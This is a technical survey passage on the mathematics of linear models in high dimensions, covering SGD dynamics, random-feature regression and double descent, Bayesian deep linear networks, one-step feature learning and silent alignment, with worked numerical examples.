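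Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one sample, or a small batch, at each step. The simplest version picks a random sample i and adds (a/n)(yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)xᵢ to the weights b, where a sets the step size. On average, n such steps match gradient flow run for time a. The random choice of samples adds noise whose strength is proportional to the current training error.

Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *SGD in the Large*, prove that the training error L nonetheless follows a deterministic curve in the proportional limit. With time measured as in gradient flow, it solves

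L(t) = L₀(t) + aγ ∫₀ᵗ K(t − u) L(u) du, where K(t) is the average of s²e^(−2st)

L₀ is the training error of gradient flow, and the average is over the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. The integral adds up the noise from all earlier times u, as damped by later steps. An equation like this, where the unknown function also appears inside an integral over its own past, is called a Volterra equation. The proof requires a data matrix whose distribution does not change under rotations, and batches no larger than about n^(1/5). The limit does not depend on the batch size.

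For isotropic features, K integrates to ½, so the final training error is L₀(∞)/(1 − aγ/2). SGD becomes unstable at a = 2/γ. Each sample has squared length close to p, so a step on it multiplies its residual by about 1 − aγ, and the residual grows in magnitude when a exceeds 2/γ.

The test error satisfies a similar formula, with the training error L still driving the noise:

R(t) = R₀(t) + aγ ∫₀ᵗ K₁(t − u) L(u) du, where K₁(t) is the average of se^(−2st)

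R₀ is the gradient-flow curve from the table. At γ = 0.9 with a = 1 and σ² = 1, SGD raises the final training error from 0.1 to 0.18 and the final test error from 9 to 9.08. Above the threshold, the SGD noise vanishes as the training error goes to zero, so SGD ends at the same test error as gradient flow.

The added term is never negative, so the noise in SGD cannot improve the test error in this model. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*. The average of the SGD weights follows gradient flow, and because the test error is convex, the average error is at least the error of the average weights. The argument also holds when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, but it does not cover neural networks with several trained layers, whose loss is not convex.

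In the same analysis, the benefit of SGD is speed. Its training time depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, while that of full-batch gradient descent with momentum is sensitive to the largest one. SGD is therefore faster when a few eigenvalues are very large, as in the standard image data sets that Paquette, Adlam and colleagues tested, and momentum is faster for uncorrelated Gaussian features. Under a fixed computing budget, SGD can reach a lower test error only because it has progressed further in training, and experimenters can easily mistake this for regularisation.

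Overfitting late in training also requires reusing the data. If every step uses a fresh sample, SGD minimises the test error directly, and the late rise in the table does not occur.

### Correlated features and recent results

*Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) extends the integral equations beyond rotation-invariant data. It replaces rotation invariance with conditions on the resolvent of XXᵀ, which roughly require that no single sample dominates an eigenvector, and n and p need only be polynomially related. The equations are for a fixed set of training inputs, so a formula in Σ also requires averaging over the inputs.

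For correlated features this is harder than for ridge. Without label noise, the gradient-flow error is βᵀe^(−tΣ̂)Σe^(−tΣ̂)β, and Σ does not commute with Σ̂. Each exponential is a combination of resolvents at different complex penalties, so the calculation needs a deterministic equivalent for two resolvents at two penalties λ and λ′. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models*, derive it:

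(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λ′I)⁻¹ ≃ (κκ′/λλ′) · (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σ(Σ + κ′I)⁻¹ / (1 − γ df2(κ, κ′))

Here κ and κ′ are the effective ridges for λ and λ′, and df2(κ, κ′) is the average of η²/((η + κ)(η + κ′)) over the eigenvalues η of Σ. When the two penalties are equal, the denominator is 1 − v, as in the ridge formula. Integrating over both penalties gives the gradient-flow error at any time. The simpler one-resolvent equivalent gives the kernels for SGD.

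The result applies to SGD on a fixed training set, with Gaussian inputs of any covariance and a noisy linear target. It assumes small steps, with the ratio of step size to batch size held fixed, and it drops one noise term that is negligible in high dimensions. The derivation sums diagrams and is not a complete proof. It relies on earlier work to reduce SGD to an integral equation, and that work is rigorous only in some settings.

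In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) study SGD that uses each sample once and adds Gaussian noise to every step to protect the privacy of the data. Their predicted test error is the sum of three terms, which come from gradient flow, the random choice of samples and the privacy noise. Their theorem requires the largest eigenvalue of Σ to stay bounded, a linear target with label noise whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and at most about p ln p samples. For moderate privacy noise, the gap between SGD's test error and the prediction then shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√p.

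Integral equations of this kind also cover other algorithms and targets. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) derives one for SGD with momentum, again with a deterministic term plus a term that depends on past losses. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) treats labels that depend nonlinearly on a few projections of the input. Its equations involve correlations between the weights at different times, and they reduce to a single equation for the loss when the loss is squared and the target is linear.

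## What happens when a random layer is frozen in front of the trained weights?

In ordinary regression, the number of trained weights equals the number of input features, so enlarging the model also changes the data. In a random-feature model, a frozen first layer mixes the p input features into N units, and training fits only the N weights on those units. The width N can therefore grow while the inputs and the target stay the same.

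The simplest version has no activation function. Its prediction is

f(x) = xᵀFw

F is a p by N matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance 1/N, and w holds the N trained weights, fitted by ridge regression with penalty λ. The network computes a linear function of x with weight vector Fw, so the excess test error measures how far Fw is from β.

This network can learn only linear functions of its inputs, but Atanasov and colleagues describe how it can still model a neural network. In their reading, the p inputs stand for a very large set of features, such as those of an infinitely wide network, and a finite network receives N random mixtures of them.

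### The ridge grows twice

For a fixed F, this is ridge regression on N correlated Gaussian features with covariance FᵀΣF. Finite samples therefore raise λ to a larger penalty

κ₁ = λ/(1 − d₁/n)

where d₁ is the sum of s/(s + κ₁) over the eigenvalues s of FᵀΣF. It counts the directions that the fit in effect learns.

FᵀΣF is itself random. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Σ^½FFᵀΣ^½, which has the form of a sample covariance with the N units in place of the n samples. The product rule for S-transforms therefore applies a second time. A penalty κ₁ on FᵀΣF has the same degrees of freedom as a larger penalty κ on Σ, with κ = κ₁/(1 − d₁/N) and d₁ = p df1(κ). Together,

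κ = λ / [(1 − (p/n) df1(κ)) (1 − (p/N) df1(κ))]

This equation is symmetric in the number of samples n and the number of units N. If λ goes to zero and p is larger than n or N, one of the two brackets must go to zero, so d₁ tends to the smaller of n and N. That smaller number determines κ, and therefore how much of the target the network can learn.

The test error is not symmetric in n and N. Let f = η/(η + κ) be the learned fraction of a direction with eigenvalue η, so that d₁ = Σf, and let d₂ = Σf². The general result of Atanasov and colleagues, rearranged, is

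R = (b + σ²v)/(1 − v)

b = Σ ηβ² [u(1 − f)² + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

v = (1/n) Σ [u f² + (1 − u) f]

u = (N − d₁)/(N − d₂)

The derivation starts from the ridge formula with F fixed. Its signal term contains the derivative of (Σ^½FFᵀΣ^½ + κ₁I)⁻¹ with respect to κ₁, so the deterministic equivalent of a single inverse is again enough. The chain rule introduces u, the percentage by which κ grows when κ₁ grows by 1%.

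An infinitely wide layer has u = 1, which gives the ridge formula. A finite width replaces some of the squares (1 − f)² and f² with the larger numbers 1 − f and f, so at the same κ it can only raise the error. The total test error is still the training error divided by (1 − d₁/n)², and the width enters only through d₁.

### Why the peak sits at N = n

Take no penalty, and let M(K) be the sum Σ(1 − f)ηβ² at the κ for which d₁ = K. If N is smaller than both n and p, then u = 0 and

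R + σ² = (M(N) + σ²)/(1 − N/n)

M(N) is the error that remains even with unlimited samples, because N units cannot represent the whole target. For Gaussian inputs, this missing part acts as extra label noise, as omitted features do, and the rest of the problem is ordinary least squares with N features. More samples shrink the factor 1/(1 − N/n) towards one, but only more width lowers M(N).

If n is smaller than both N and p,

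R = R∞ + (M(n) + σ²) · n/(N − n)

where R∞ is the error of the minimum-norm interpolator on the raw inputs. Now the samples are the limit, and more width only removes the last term. Both expressions become infinite at N = n, the interpolation threshold, even without label noise, because M(n) is positive.

If p is the smallest of the three, the frozen layer loses nothing and the error is σ²p/(n − p), whatever the width.

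Bach proves these formulas for a single frozen layer, allowing non-Gaussian entries with light tails in both the data and F. Past N = n, the error falls steadily as N grows and approaches that of the interpolator on the raw inputs, which can be fitted directly without the frozen layer.

### An isotropic example at three widths

In the earlier isotropic example (r² = 5, σ² = 1), with 100 samples and 200 features, M(K) = r²(1 − K/p) and R∞ is 3.5.

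- With N = 50, the units miss M(50) = 3.75 of the signal. The total test error is 4.75/0.5 = 9.5, so the excess error is 8.5.
- With N = 200, M(100) is 2.5 and the error is 3.5 + 3.5 × 1 = 7.
- With N = 1,000, the error is 3.5 + 3.5/9 = 3.89.

In the middle case, F is square and invertible, so the network can represent every linear function, yet its error is twice that of regression on the raw inputs. This is because the fit picks the shortest w, which does not give the shortest Fw when F is random. An F with perpendicular columns of equal length adds less error. Atanasov and colleagues find that it multiplies the width term by (1 − N/p)/(1 − n/p), which is zero at N = p. In the isotropic case, using such an F is equivalent to picking N of the features at random, as Belkin and colleagues do.

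In this example the error rises as the width grows from zero to the peak, so there is no first descent. Correlated features can produce one. The next table uses 200 samples, 400 features, eigenvalues proportional to 1/k and a β spread evenly over the directions. The signal variance is 1 and σ² is 0.25.

| Width N | Excess test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 200 | infinite |
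| 400 | 0.96 |
| 800 | 0.67 |
| no limit | 0.52 |

This is double descent for one fixed problem, with the same inputs and target in every row. A network needs about 600 units to beat the best narrow one. Bach's simulations with the same n, p and kind of spectrum, using random signs for the data and F, follow the formulas closely.

### Several frozen layers

With L frozen layers of widths N₁ to N_L, each layer adds one more S-transform to the product, and so one more bracket to the equation:

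κ = λ / [(1 − d₁/n)(1 − d₁/N₁) ⋯ (1 − d₁/N_L)]

Suppose there is no penalty and the narrowest layer has fewer units than there are samples or features. Then only that layer matters, because the network can reach a uniformly random subspace of that dimension whatever the other layers do. If n is the smallest number, the width term becomes a sum over layers:

R = R∞ + (M(n) + σ²) · Σ n/(N_ℓ − n)

In the isotropic example, one frozen layer of 1,000 units adds 0.39 to the error. Four such layers add 1.56 and bring the error to 5.06, slightly worse than predicting zero, even though each layer has ten times as many units as there are training samples.

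### Splitting the variance

So far, "variance" has meant the error from label noise, but the training set and the frozen weights are random too. To measure how much of the error each of them causes, Atanasov and colleagues extend a scheme by Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington, which averages the fitted predictor over some sources of randomness and measures how much it still varies with the others.

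Averaging over the frozen layers, training data and noise leaves the bias, Σ(1 − f)²ηβ². Averaging over only the frozen layers and noise leaves the part due to the data alone. The interaction parts are found by subtracting the separate parts. Noise contributes nothing, either alone or combined with the features, because averaging over training sets cancels it. The table splits the errors of the isotropic example into these parts.

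| Part of the error | N = 50 | N = 200 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 2.81 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Data | 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Data and noise | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Features | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Data and features | 3.35 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| Data, features and noise | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Total | 8.50 | 7.00 | 3.89 |

Averaging the predictions of E networks, trained on the same samples but each with its own frozen layer, divides the three parts that involve features by E. All the parts that diverge at N = n are among these three, so a large enough ensemble has no peak there. The remainder is 3.36 for the narrow networks and 3.5 for the two wider kinds.

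In the limit of many networks, the average is exactly ridge regression on the raw inputs, with an effective penalty of λ/(1 − d₁/N). When the networks are trained without a penalty and are wider than n, the effective penalty is zero and the ensemble is the minimum-norm interpolator. When they are trained without a penalty but are narrower than n, the effective penalty is κ(1 − N/n), which is positive. Networks of 76 units give an effective penalty of 0.4, the best possible in this example, so their average reaches the best ridge error of 3.11, while each network alone has an error of about 16.

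### Nonlinear frozen layers

Real networks apply an activation function g to each unit, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the inputs are high-dimensional and the frozen weights random, the number a that enters a unit is close to a standard Gaussian. Split g(a) into a constant, a multiple of a, and a remainder:

μ₀ = E[g(a)], μ₁ = E[a·g(a)], μ∗² = E[g(a)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²

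The remainder is uncorrelated with the inputs. Two units have nearly uncorrelated remainders because their random weight vectors are almost perpendicular. The recipe is to replace the remainder with fresh Gaussian noise, independent across units and samples:

g(a) → μ₀ + μ₁a + μ∗z

In the proportional limit, the test error does not change. For the ReLU, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ∗² is about 0.091, so the noise has 0.36 times the variance of the linear part (q = μ∗²/μ₁² = 0.36).

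Atanasov and colleagues show that this noise is equivalent to adding infinitely many, infinitely weak input directions, which have total variance pq and on which the target does not depend. For isotropic frozen weights, the earlier formulas then hold with d₁ replaced by d₁ + pq/κ and d₂ unchanged. Because the number of input directions is no longer finite, the peak stays at N = n even when N and n both exceed p.

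The noise also regularises, as feature noise does in ordinary regression. A very wide nonlinear layer trained with no penalty gives the same predictions as ridge regression on the raw inputs with a penalty of γq. In the isotropic example, this built-in penalty is 0.73 for the ReLU, and the error is 3.16, compared with 3.5 for a very wide linear layer.

The recipe grew out of the first complete solution of such a model, in Mei and Montanari's *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019). The inputs and frozen weight vectors are uniformly distributed on spheres in p dimensions, and N, n and p grow in proportion. The target is a linear function plus, optionally, a random nonlinear one. For any positive λ, they prove a closed formula for the test error of ridge regression on the units, and then evaluate it as λ goes to zero. They conjecture that the test error of the minimum-norm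 interpolator has the same limit.

The formula reproduces the whole double-descent curve. Without a penalty, both the bias and the variance become infinite at N = n, then fall steadily as N increases further. The bias here is the error that remains after averaging over label noise alone, so it includes the interaction between data and features. A well-chosen penalty removes the peak, and the widest networks then have the lowest error in all the cases that Mei and Montanari plot. Earlier solvable models needed special assumptions about missing features to get that result.

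Very wide networks do best with no explicit penalty when the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a critical value, because the built-in penalty γq is then already larger than the best penalty, σ²γ/r². The published expression for the critical value simplifies to μ₁²/μ∗², which is 2.75 for the ReLU.

The network learns only the linear part of the target, and the nonlinear part acts as label noise. Mei and Montanari checked this with 300 samples in 100 dimensions, using three targets with the same linear part. One had label noise of variance 0.5, and the other two had no noise but a quadratic term of variance 0.5. The three error curves nearly coincided. A random-feature model needs N and n to grow roughly like p² before it can learn quadratic terms, and at that scale this form of the recipe no longer applies.

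### Scaling in width and samples

Return to the linear layer, with power-law eigenvalues ηₖ = k^(−α), α above 1, and signal variances ηₖβₖ² = k^(−1−δ). Let K be the number of learned directions d₁. With a substantial penalty K is about λ^(−1/α), and without one it is about the smaller of n and N. Up to constant factors and away from the peak, the results of Atanasov and colleagues amount to

R ≈ K^(−ω) + K^(−ω′) · K/N + σ² · K/n

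where ω is the smaller of δ and 2α, as before, and ω′ is the smaller of δ and α. The terms come from the unlearned target, the finite width and the label noise.

Suppose there is no noise and no penalty. When N is well below n, K is N, the error falls like N^(−ω′), and more samples barely help. When n is below N and δ is at most α, the error falls like n^(−δ), and width matters little until n comes close to N.

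Targets with δ above α behave differently. These are the targets whose weight vector β keeps a finite length however many features there are. The first term then falls faster with n than the width term does, so the width term takes over when n reaches about

N^(1/(1 + c)), where c is the smaller of δ − α and α

From there on, the error falls only like n^(1−α)/N. With α = 1.5, δ = 3.6 and 1,000 units, the switch comes at about 16 samples, and the decay slows from n⁻³ to n^(−1/2). The network then has about sixty times as many trained weights as samples, yet its finite width already limits its accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues simulated this case with 10,000 input features and a penalty small enough to matter only near the peak. Past the switch, most of the error came from differences between frozen layers, so averaging networks would remove that part. Label noise can hide this regime because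 it dominates the error once σ² exceeds K^(−ω′)·n/N.

Shortly after Atanasov and colleagues first released these results in 2024, Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz published compatible rates for a single frozen layer whose width grows as a power of n.

In all these regimes, the scarcer of N and n has an exponent that depends on the data, while the other adds a correction inversely proportional to its size. The exception is a frozen layer with correlated weights. If the covariance of those weights has eigenvalues k^(−a) with a between ½ and 1, the width correction shrinks only like N^(−(1−a)/a), and if a exceeds 1, it never disappears, however wide the layer is. Strong correlations leave fewer effective directions for the signal to pass through. Independent layers also cannot align their strong directions with one another or with the target, and Atanasov and colleagues suggest that such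 alignment is an important part of what full training adds.

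## What can be computed when every layer of a linear network is trained?

Training the layers instead of freezing them lets them line up with one another and with the target, but it makes the problem harder. Take a linear network with one hidden layer and train both of its layers:

f(x) = aᵀWx

Here W is an N by p matrix and a is a vector of N weights. The network still computes a linear function of the input, with weight vector b = Wᵀa, so its training error depends on b exactly as in ordinary regression. But W and a are both trained and b is their product, so the fitted weights no longer come from a single linear equation, as they did in ridge regression.

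Gradient flow shows what changes. Let g = Xᵀ(y − Xb)/n, the direction in which a one-layer model would move. If both layers follow the gradient of half the training error, a changes at the rate Wg and W at the rate agᵀ, so

db/dt = (‖a‖²I + WᵀW) g

The matrix in brackets is the identity in ordinary regression and the constant WᵀW when the first layer is frozen, but it changes with the weights when every layer is trained. The components of the weights along the eigenvectors of the sample covariance, which evolve independently in ordinary regression, then influence one another, and no known formula gives the test error during training for general data. Exact results exist for particular starting weights, particular data, the average over all networks that fit the labels, and a single training step.

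### Very small starting weights

The matrix aaᵀ − WWᵀ stays constant during gradient flow, because its two terms change at the same rate. If all the weights start close to zero, aaᵀ and WWᵀ therefore remain almost equal. This forces W to have rank one, meaning that every hidden unit computes a multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs. The equation for b becomes

db/dt = ‖b‖ (g + b̂b̂ᵀg), where b̂ = b/‖b‖

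The speed is proportional to the length of b, so training begins with a plateau, which lasts longer the smaller the starting weights are.

Every change to W is a multiple of agᵀ, and g is a combination of the training inputs, so b stays in their span apart from the tiny starting values. The same is true of one-layer gradient descent from zero. With more features than samples, the two-layer network therefore also ends near the minimum-norm interpolator, and the one-layer formula gives its test error.

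Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, write out the formula for a spiked covariance Σ = I + hμμᵀ, where μ is a unit vector and h is the strength of the spike. The labels have no noise, and the network is at least as wide as the input. Let A be the cosine of the angle between β and μ. In the proportional limit with γ above 1,

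R = r²(1 − 1/γ) [1 − A² + A²(1 + h)/(1 + h/γ)²]

Setting h = 0 recovers the isotropic bias. With three features per sample and h = 20, the network misses 67% of the signal variance if β is perpendicular to the spike, 9% if A = 0.5 and 1% if β points along the spike. Simulations with 3,000 inputs and 3,000 hidden units match the formula closely. The formula does not depend on the width N, whereas a frozen random layer of 3,000 units would add an error that depends on N.

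### The path to that solution

Closed formulas for the whole path exist mainly for whitened inputs, whose sample covariance Σ̂ is exactly the identity. In that case g = β̂ − b, where β̂ is the least-squares solution. Starting from tiny weights, b soon points along β̂, and its length ℓ then obeys

dℓ/dt = 2ℓ(‖β̂‖ − ℓ)

The solution is an S-shaped curve with a plateau, a quick rise and a levelling off. If the network has several outputs, a matrix of input–output correlations takes the place of β̂. Each singular value of this matrix measures the strength of one input–output direction. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2013 that the network learns each direction along its own S-shaped curve if the starting weights are small or suitably aligned. If the starting weights have size w₀, the network learns a direction of strength c at a time of about ln(1/w₀)/c, so it learns strong directions first.

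Whitening needs at least as many samples as features, so these solutions cannot trace an error curve across the interpolation threshold.

Watanabe and colleagues drop the whitening assumption and follow the path for the spiked covariance, with a fixed number of features and unlimited samples. At the start, b is nearly zero and g is Σβ, so b grows along Σβ, which is tilted towards the spike. b turns towards β only once this component has nearly stopped growing. They prove that two coupled equations describe the whole path up to an error proportional to the size of the starting weights.

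One of their examples has h = 20, A = 0.3, r = 1 and starting weights of about 10⁻⁵. By their formula, the plateau ends near t = 1.7, compared with 11.5 for isotropic inputs. The first phase explains about 70% of the label variance. The speed of the second phase depends on the input variance along the direction that is still missing. That variance is 1.45 here, compared with 20.6 along Σβ. If β is parallel or perpendicular to the spike, Σβ is a multiple of β and there is no second phase.

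With unlimited samples there is no gap between training and test error, so this analysis describes how fast the network learns. In the proportional limit, Watanabe and colleagues give a formula only for the end of training.

### The average over all networks that fit the data

A Bayesian analysis avoids the path. Its prior makes all the weights independent Gaussians, scaled so that the squared length of b averages q. Conditioning on the labels gives the posterior, and a network drawn from it is a typical network that fits the data, with a preference for small weights. Physicists obtain the posterior as the equilibrium of training with a little added noise.

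Li and Sompolinsky (2020) solved this problem in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* for linear networks of any fixed depth, in the limit where n, p and N grow in proportion. They integrated over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each integration removes a layer and multiplies the kernel of the layer below by a single number. A layer's kernel is the matrix of inner products between its responses to the training inputs.

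*Feature learning in finite-width Bayesian deep linear networks* (Bassetti, Gherardi and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact description of finite networks that leads to the same answer. In a network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights a, b = Wᵀa is a sum of Gaussian vectors, so it is Gaussian with variance qQ/p in every component, where Q is proportional to ‖a‖² and averages 1. The network is therefore Bayesian linear regression with a random prior scale Q. For every Q, the posterior mean of b is the minimum-norm interpolator β̂, and b varies around it with variance qQ/p in each of the p − n directions orthogonal to the training inputs.

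The labels also carry information about Q. Let G = γ‖β̂‖²/q, which compares the squared length that the labels suggest for b with the length that the prior assumes. Given the labels, the probability density of Q is proportional to

Q^(N/2−1) e^(−NQ/2) · Q^(−n/2) e^(−nG/(2Q))

The first two factors are the prior density of Q, and the last two are the density of the labels given Q. When n and N are large, Q concentrates at the maximum u of this expression, which solves

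1 − u = (n/N)(1 − G/u)

For isotropic Gaussian inputs with γ above 1, the excess test error of one network drawn from the posterior is then

R = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) + qu(1 − 1/γ)

The first two terms are the error of the minimum-norm interpolator, and the third is the scatter. With L hidden layers of width N, the scale is a product of L random factors. The right-hand side of the equation for u then contains u^L instead of u, as in Li and Sompolinsky's result, and the scatter term also contains u^L. Their equation holds for arbitrary training inputs and labels, and only the formula for R assumes isotropic data.

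### Why a trained narrow layer gives no peak

Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan compared random with learned features in this Bayesian setting for isotropic Gaussian data, using the replica method to average over training sets. The formulas here allow the same comparison for the running example with 100 samples, 200 features, r² = 5 and σ² = 1. Here q = 5, so the prior assumes the correct squared length. If the first layer is frozen, the posterior covers only the output weights, and the scatter is q(1 − n/N)(1 − 1/γ) for N above n.

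| Width N | Frozen first layer | Both layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.50 | 6.62 |
| 100 | infinite | 6.46 |
| 200 | 8.25 | 6.31 |
| 1,000 | 6.14 | 6.09 |
| no limit | 6.00 | 6.00 |

A frozen first layer confines b to a random subspace of N dimensions. At N = n, normally only one vector in that subspace fits the labels, and it is usually very long. If the first layer is trained, even a network with one hidden unit can represent every linear function, because b is then a number times a freely chosen vector. With more features than samples, the labels therefore leave p − n directions of b undetermined at any width. Li and Sompolinsky make the related point that a network with fewer units than samples cannot fit the labels by adjusting the output weights alone, so its hidden weights have to change.

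The peak at n = p remains, because the interpolator's own error diverges there.

For wide networks the two columns nearly coincide. Both exceed 6 by about n/N, and a short calculation shows that this first correction is the same for any r², σ² and q. We therefore cannot tell from a small deviation from infinite width whether a network has learned its features.

The trained column falls steadily with N because G is 1.4. When G is below 1, the prior assumes weights that are too large, and narrow networks do better because the labels reduce the scale of their weights more. Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022), in *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, derive the same rule for one-hidden-layer networks with an activation function, where the kernel of an infinitely wide network replaces the inner products of the inputs. They use a Gaussian approximation that they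 conjecture to be exact in the limit. In their experiments on two image data sets, the error rose with width on one and fell on the other, as the rule predicts.

Depth makes the choice of q less important. As L grows with n/N fixed, u^L tends to G, and the scale qu^L tends to γ‖β̂‖², which does not depend on q. This scale also makes the observed labels most probable under a one-layer model. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) reaches this conclusion from exact formulas at finite size. It shows that when depth, width and sample size are comparable, a deep network with a prior chosen without looking at the data predicts like a shallow network with the data-dependent prior that makes the labels most probable. In the example, the limiting error is 7, higher than that of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer.

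Averaging many posterior draws removes the scatter and leaves the minimum-norm interpolator, whose error is 3.5 at every width. With one output, feature learning in this setting changes a single number, which does not affect the average prediction. Bassetti and colleagues show that with several outputs this number becomes a random matrix, so training can affect some combinations of outputs differently from others.

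### One gradient step

In the results so far, training every layer gives either the minimum-norm interpolator or solutions scattered randomly around it, and tuned ridge regression on the raw inputs does at least as well in the isotropic example. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) identify a case where learned features beat tuned ridge regression. They can analyse it in closed form because they stop training after one gradient step.

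Their network can have any number of hidden layers and uses mean-field scaling, in which the output is scaled by 1/N instead of 1/√N, where N is the width, and the learning rate grows with N. The output starts near zero, and the hidden features change noticeably during training even in an extremely wide network. The width goes to infinity first, while n and p stay fixed.

Before training, the kernel of every layer is close to K = XXᵀ/p. One step of size η changes the kernel of layer ℓ to

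K + (η²D/n²) K y yᵀK, where D = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ²

The added matrix has rank one and depends on how the inputs correlate with the labels. Its coefficient D grows like ℓ³/3, because all ℓ weight matrices below layer ℓ change during training and their effects partly add up. At layer 10, D is 385.

Bhandarkar and Hanin then run ridge regression with the new kernel. This amounts to ridge regression on the raw inputs with a discount on the penalty along one direction, g₀ = Xᵀy/n. Let k = η²D/p and θ = k/(1 + k‖g₀‖²). The penalty becomes λ(‖b‖² − θ(g₀ᵀb)²), and setting the gradient to zero gives

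(Σ̂ + λI) b = (1 + λθ g₀ᵀb) g₀

Without the discount, the right-hand side would be g₀ and the solution would be the ordinary ridge estimator β̂_λ. The discount multiplies the right-hand side by a number, so it multiplies the solution by the same number:

b = c β̂_λ, where c = 1/(1 − λθ g₀ᵀβ̂_λ)

One step of feature learning multiplies every ridge regression prediction by the same factor c, which is at least 1. Without a penalty, c is 1 and the step leaves the predictions unchanged.

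Ridge shrinks the weak directions of the sample covariance most, while the inflation scales all directions equally. With a small penalty and a large k, the combination roughly restores the strong directions and leaves the weak ones shrunk. Inflation also amplifies noise, so it helps only in some problems. In the proportional limit, c differs from 1 only if η²ℓ³ is at least comparable to p. With 5,000 features, reaching k = 10 requires a step size of about 224 for first-layer features and about 11 for tenth-layer features.

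### When the step lowers the test error

For the test error, Bhandarkar and Hanin use the spiked covariance again, now with label noise, r = 1 and γ above 1. They prove that some one-step estimator beats ridge regression with the best penalty whenever

(γ + h)²/[h(1 + h)(γ − 1)²] < A²/σ² < (γ + h)³/[h(1 + h)(γ − 1)³]

The ratio A²/σ² acts as a signal-to-noise ratio, because A² is the share of β's squared length that lies along the spike. For n/p = 0.2 and h = 10, the window runs from about 0.13 to 0.48. At a ratio of 0.25 with σ² = 1, the formulas give an excess error of 1.08 for the best ridge penalty and 0.93 for the features after a step with k = 10. Predicting zero would give an excess error of 3.5.

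Above the lower limit, multiplying the minimum-norm interpolator by a number slightly above 1 reduces the test error. Above the upper limit, a small ridge penalty no longer helps. The best penalty there is zero or negative, and inflation requires a positive penalty. As the spike gets stronger, the lower limit falls to 1/(γ − 1)², or 0.0625 in the example, and the upper limit grows without bound. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so gains may also occur outside the window.

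For isotropic inputs with label noise, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no combination of λ and k does better than ordinary ridge with its best penalty, and that only this ridge estimator attains the minimum. The same holds if the spike is perpendicular to β. The isotropic result is consistent with Lolas's earlier finding that no other way of shrinking the singular values of X beats tuned ridge, since the inflated estimator also works by shrinking them.

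This affects how to read the many one-step analyses that assume isotropic inputs. In networks with an activation function, one step can improve on frozen random features even for isotropic inputs, because those features have a nonlinear target to learn. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) shows that the first step on the first-layer weights adds one learned direction, and that a second step can add several if the step size is large enough. If both steps use the same samples, the second can even pick up targets that have no linear part. The paper describes the spectrum of the weights and its alignment with the target, but does not give a formula for the test error.

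### Alignment before the loss moves

Random matrix theory can also describe the whole course of training if the inputs are whitened. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, study a network with fewer hidden units than inputs, where the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion. The output weights start at zero, and the first-layer weights start as random perpendicular vectors of the same small length.

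For this initialisation, earlier work had found a closed formula for the weights at every time t, involving the input–output correlation matrix C and the random starting weights. Martin and colleagues apply a deterministic equivalent to this formula to obtain the spectrum of the network's input–output matrix at every t, and the distance between the directions the network has learned so far and its final ones.

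In the limit of small starting weights, training has two stages. In the first, at times of order one, the singular directions of the network's matrix turn towards those of C, while its singular values stay near zero and the training loss stays at its starting value. Martin and colleagues call this silent alignment, after earlier work by Atanasov and colleagues. If the network is wide enough to learn all of C, the misalignment of the input directions shrinks exponentially. If it is too narrow, training must separate the directions the network can keep from others of almost the same strength, and the misalignment shrinks only as 1/t.

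The loss falls later when w₀ is smaller, at times proportional to ln(1/w₀). By time t, the network has fully learned the singular values of C above about ln(1/w₀)/t and none of those below. With w₀ = 10⁻⁴, it learns a singular value of 2 at about t = 4.6 and one of 0.35 at about t = 26. In a small network the loss drops in one step per singular value, and in the high-dimensional limit these steps merge into a smooth curve. The remaining excess loss in that limit comes entirely from the singular values below the threshold.

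The cut-off here is sharp, unlike the gradual one in one-layer gradient flow, which learns a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of each direction. If the strong directions are signal and the weak ones noise, stopping at the right moment would separate them cleanly. Martin and colleagues suggest this but do not derive a test error, which would need a model of how the signal and the noise enter C. They also argue that alignment should occur without whitened inputs, because the input covariance drops out of the equations while the weights are tiny, but their proof of the full result needs whitening.

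### Diagonal networks and a different method

A fully connected linear network with one output and tiny starting weights ends at the shortest interpolator. A diagonal linear network, in which each input feature has its own separate path to the output, can end at a different one. Its weight vector is

b = (u² − v²)/2

where u and v are trained vectors of length p and the squares apply entry by entry. All entries of u and v start at w₀. Gradient flow keeps each product uᵢvᵢ constant, and with a suitable unit of time each weight follows

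dbᵢ/dt = √(bᵢ² + w₀⁴) · gᵢ

A weight that has already grown moves faster, so small starting weights favour solutions with a few large entries. With more features than samples and no penalty, the network converges to the interpolator with the smallest value of

Σᵢ w₀² J(bᵢ/w₀²), where J(x) = x·arcsinh(x) − √(1 + x²) + 1

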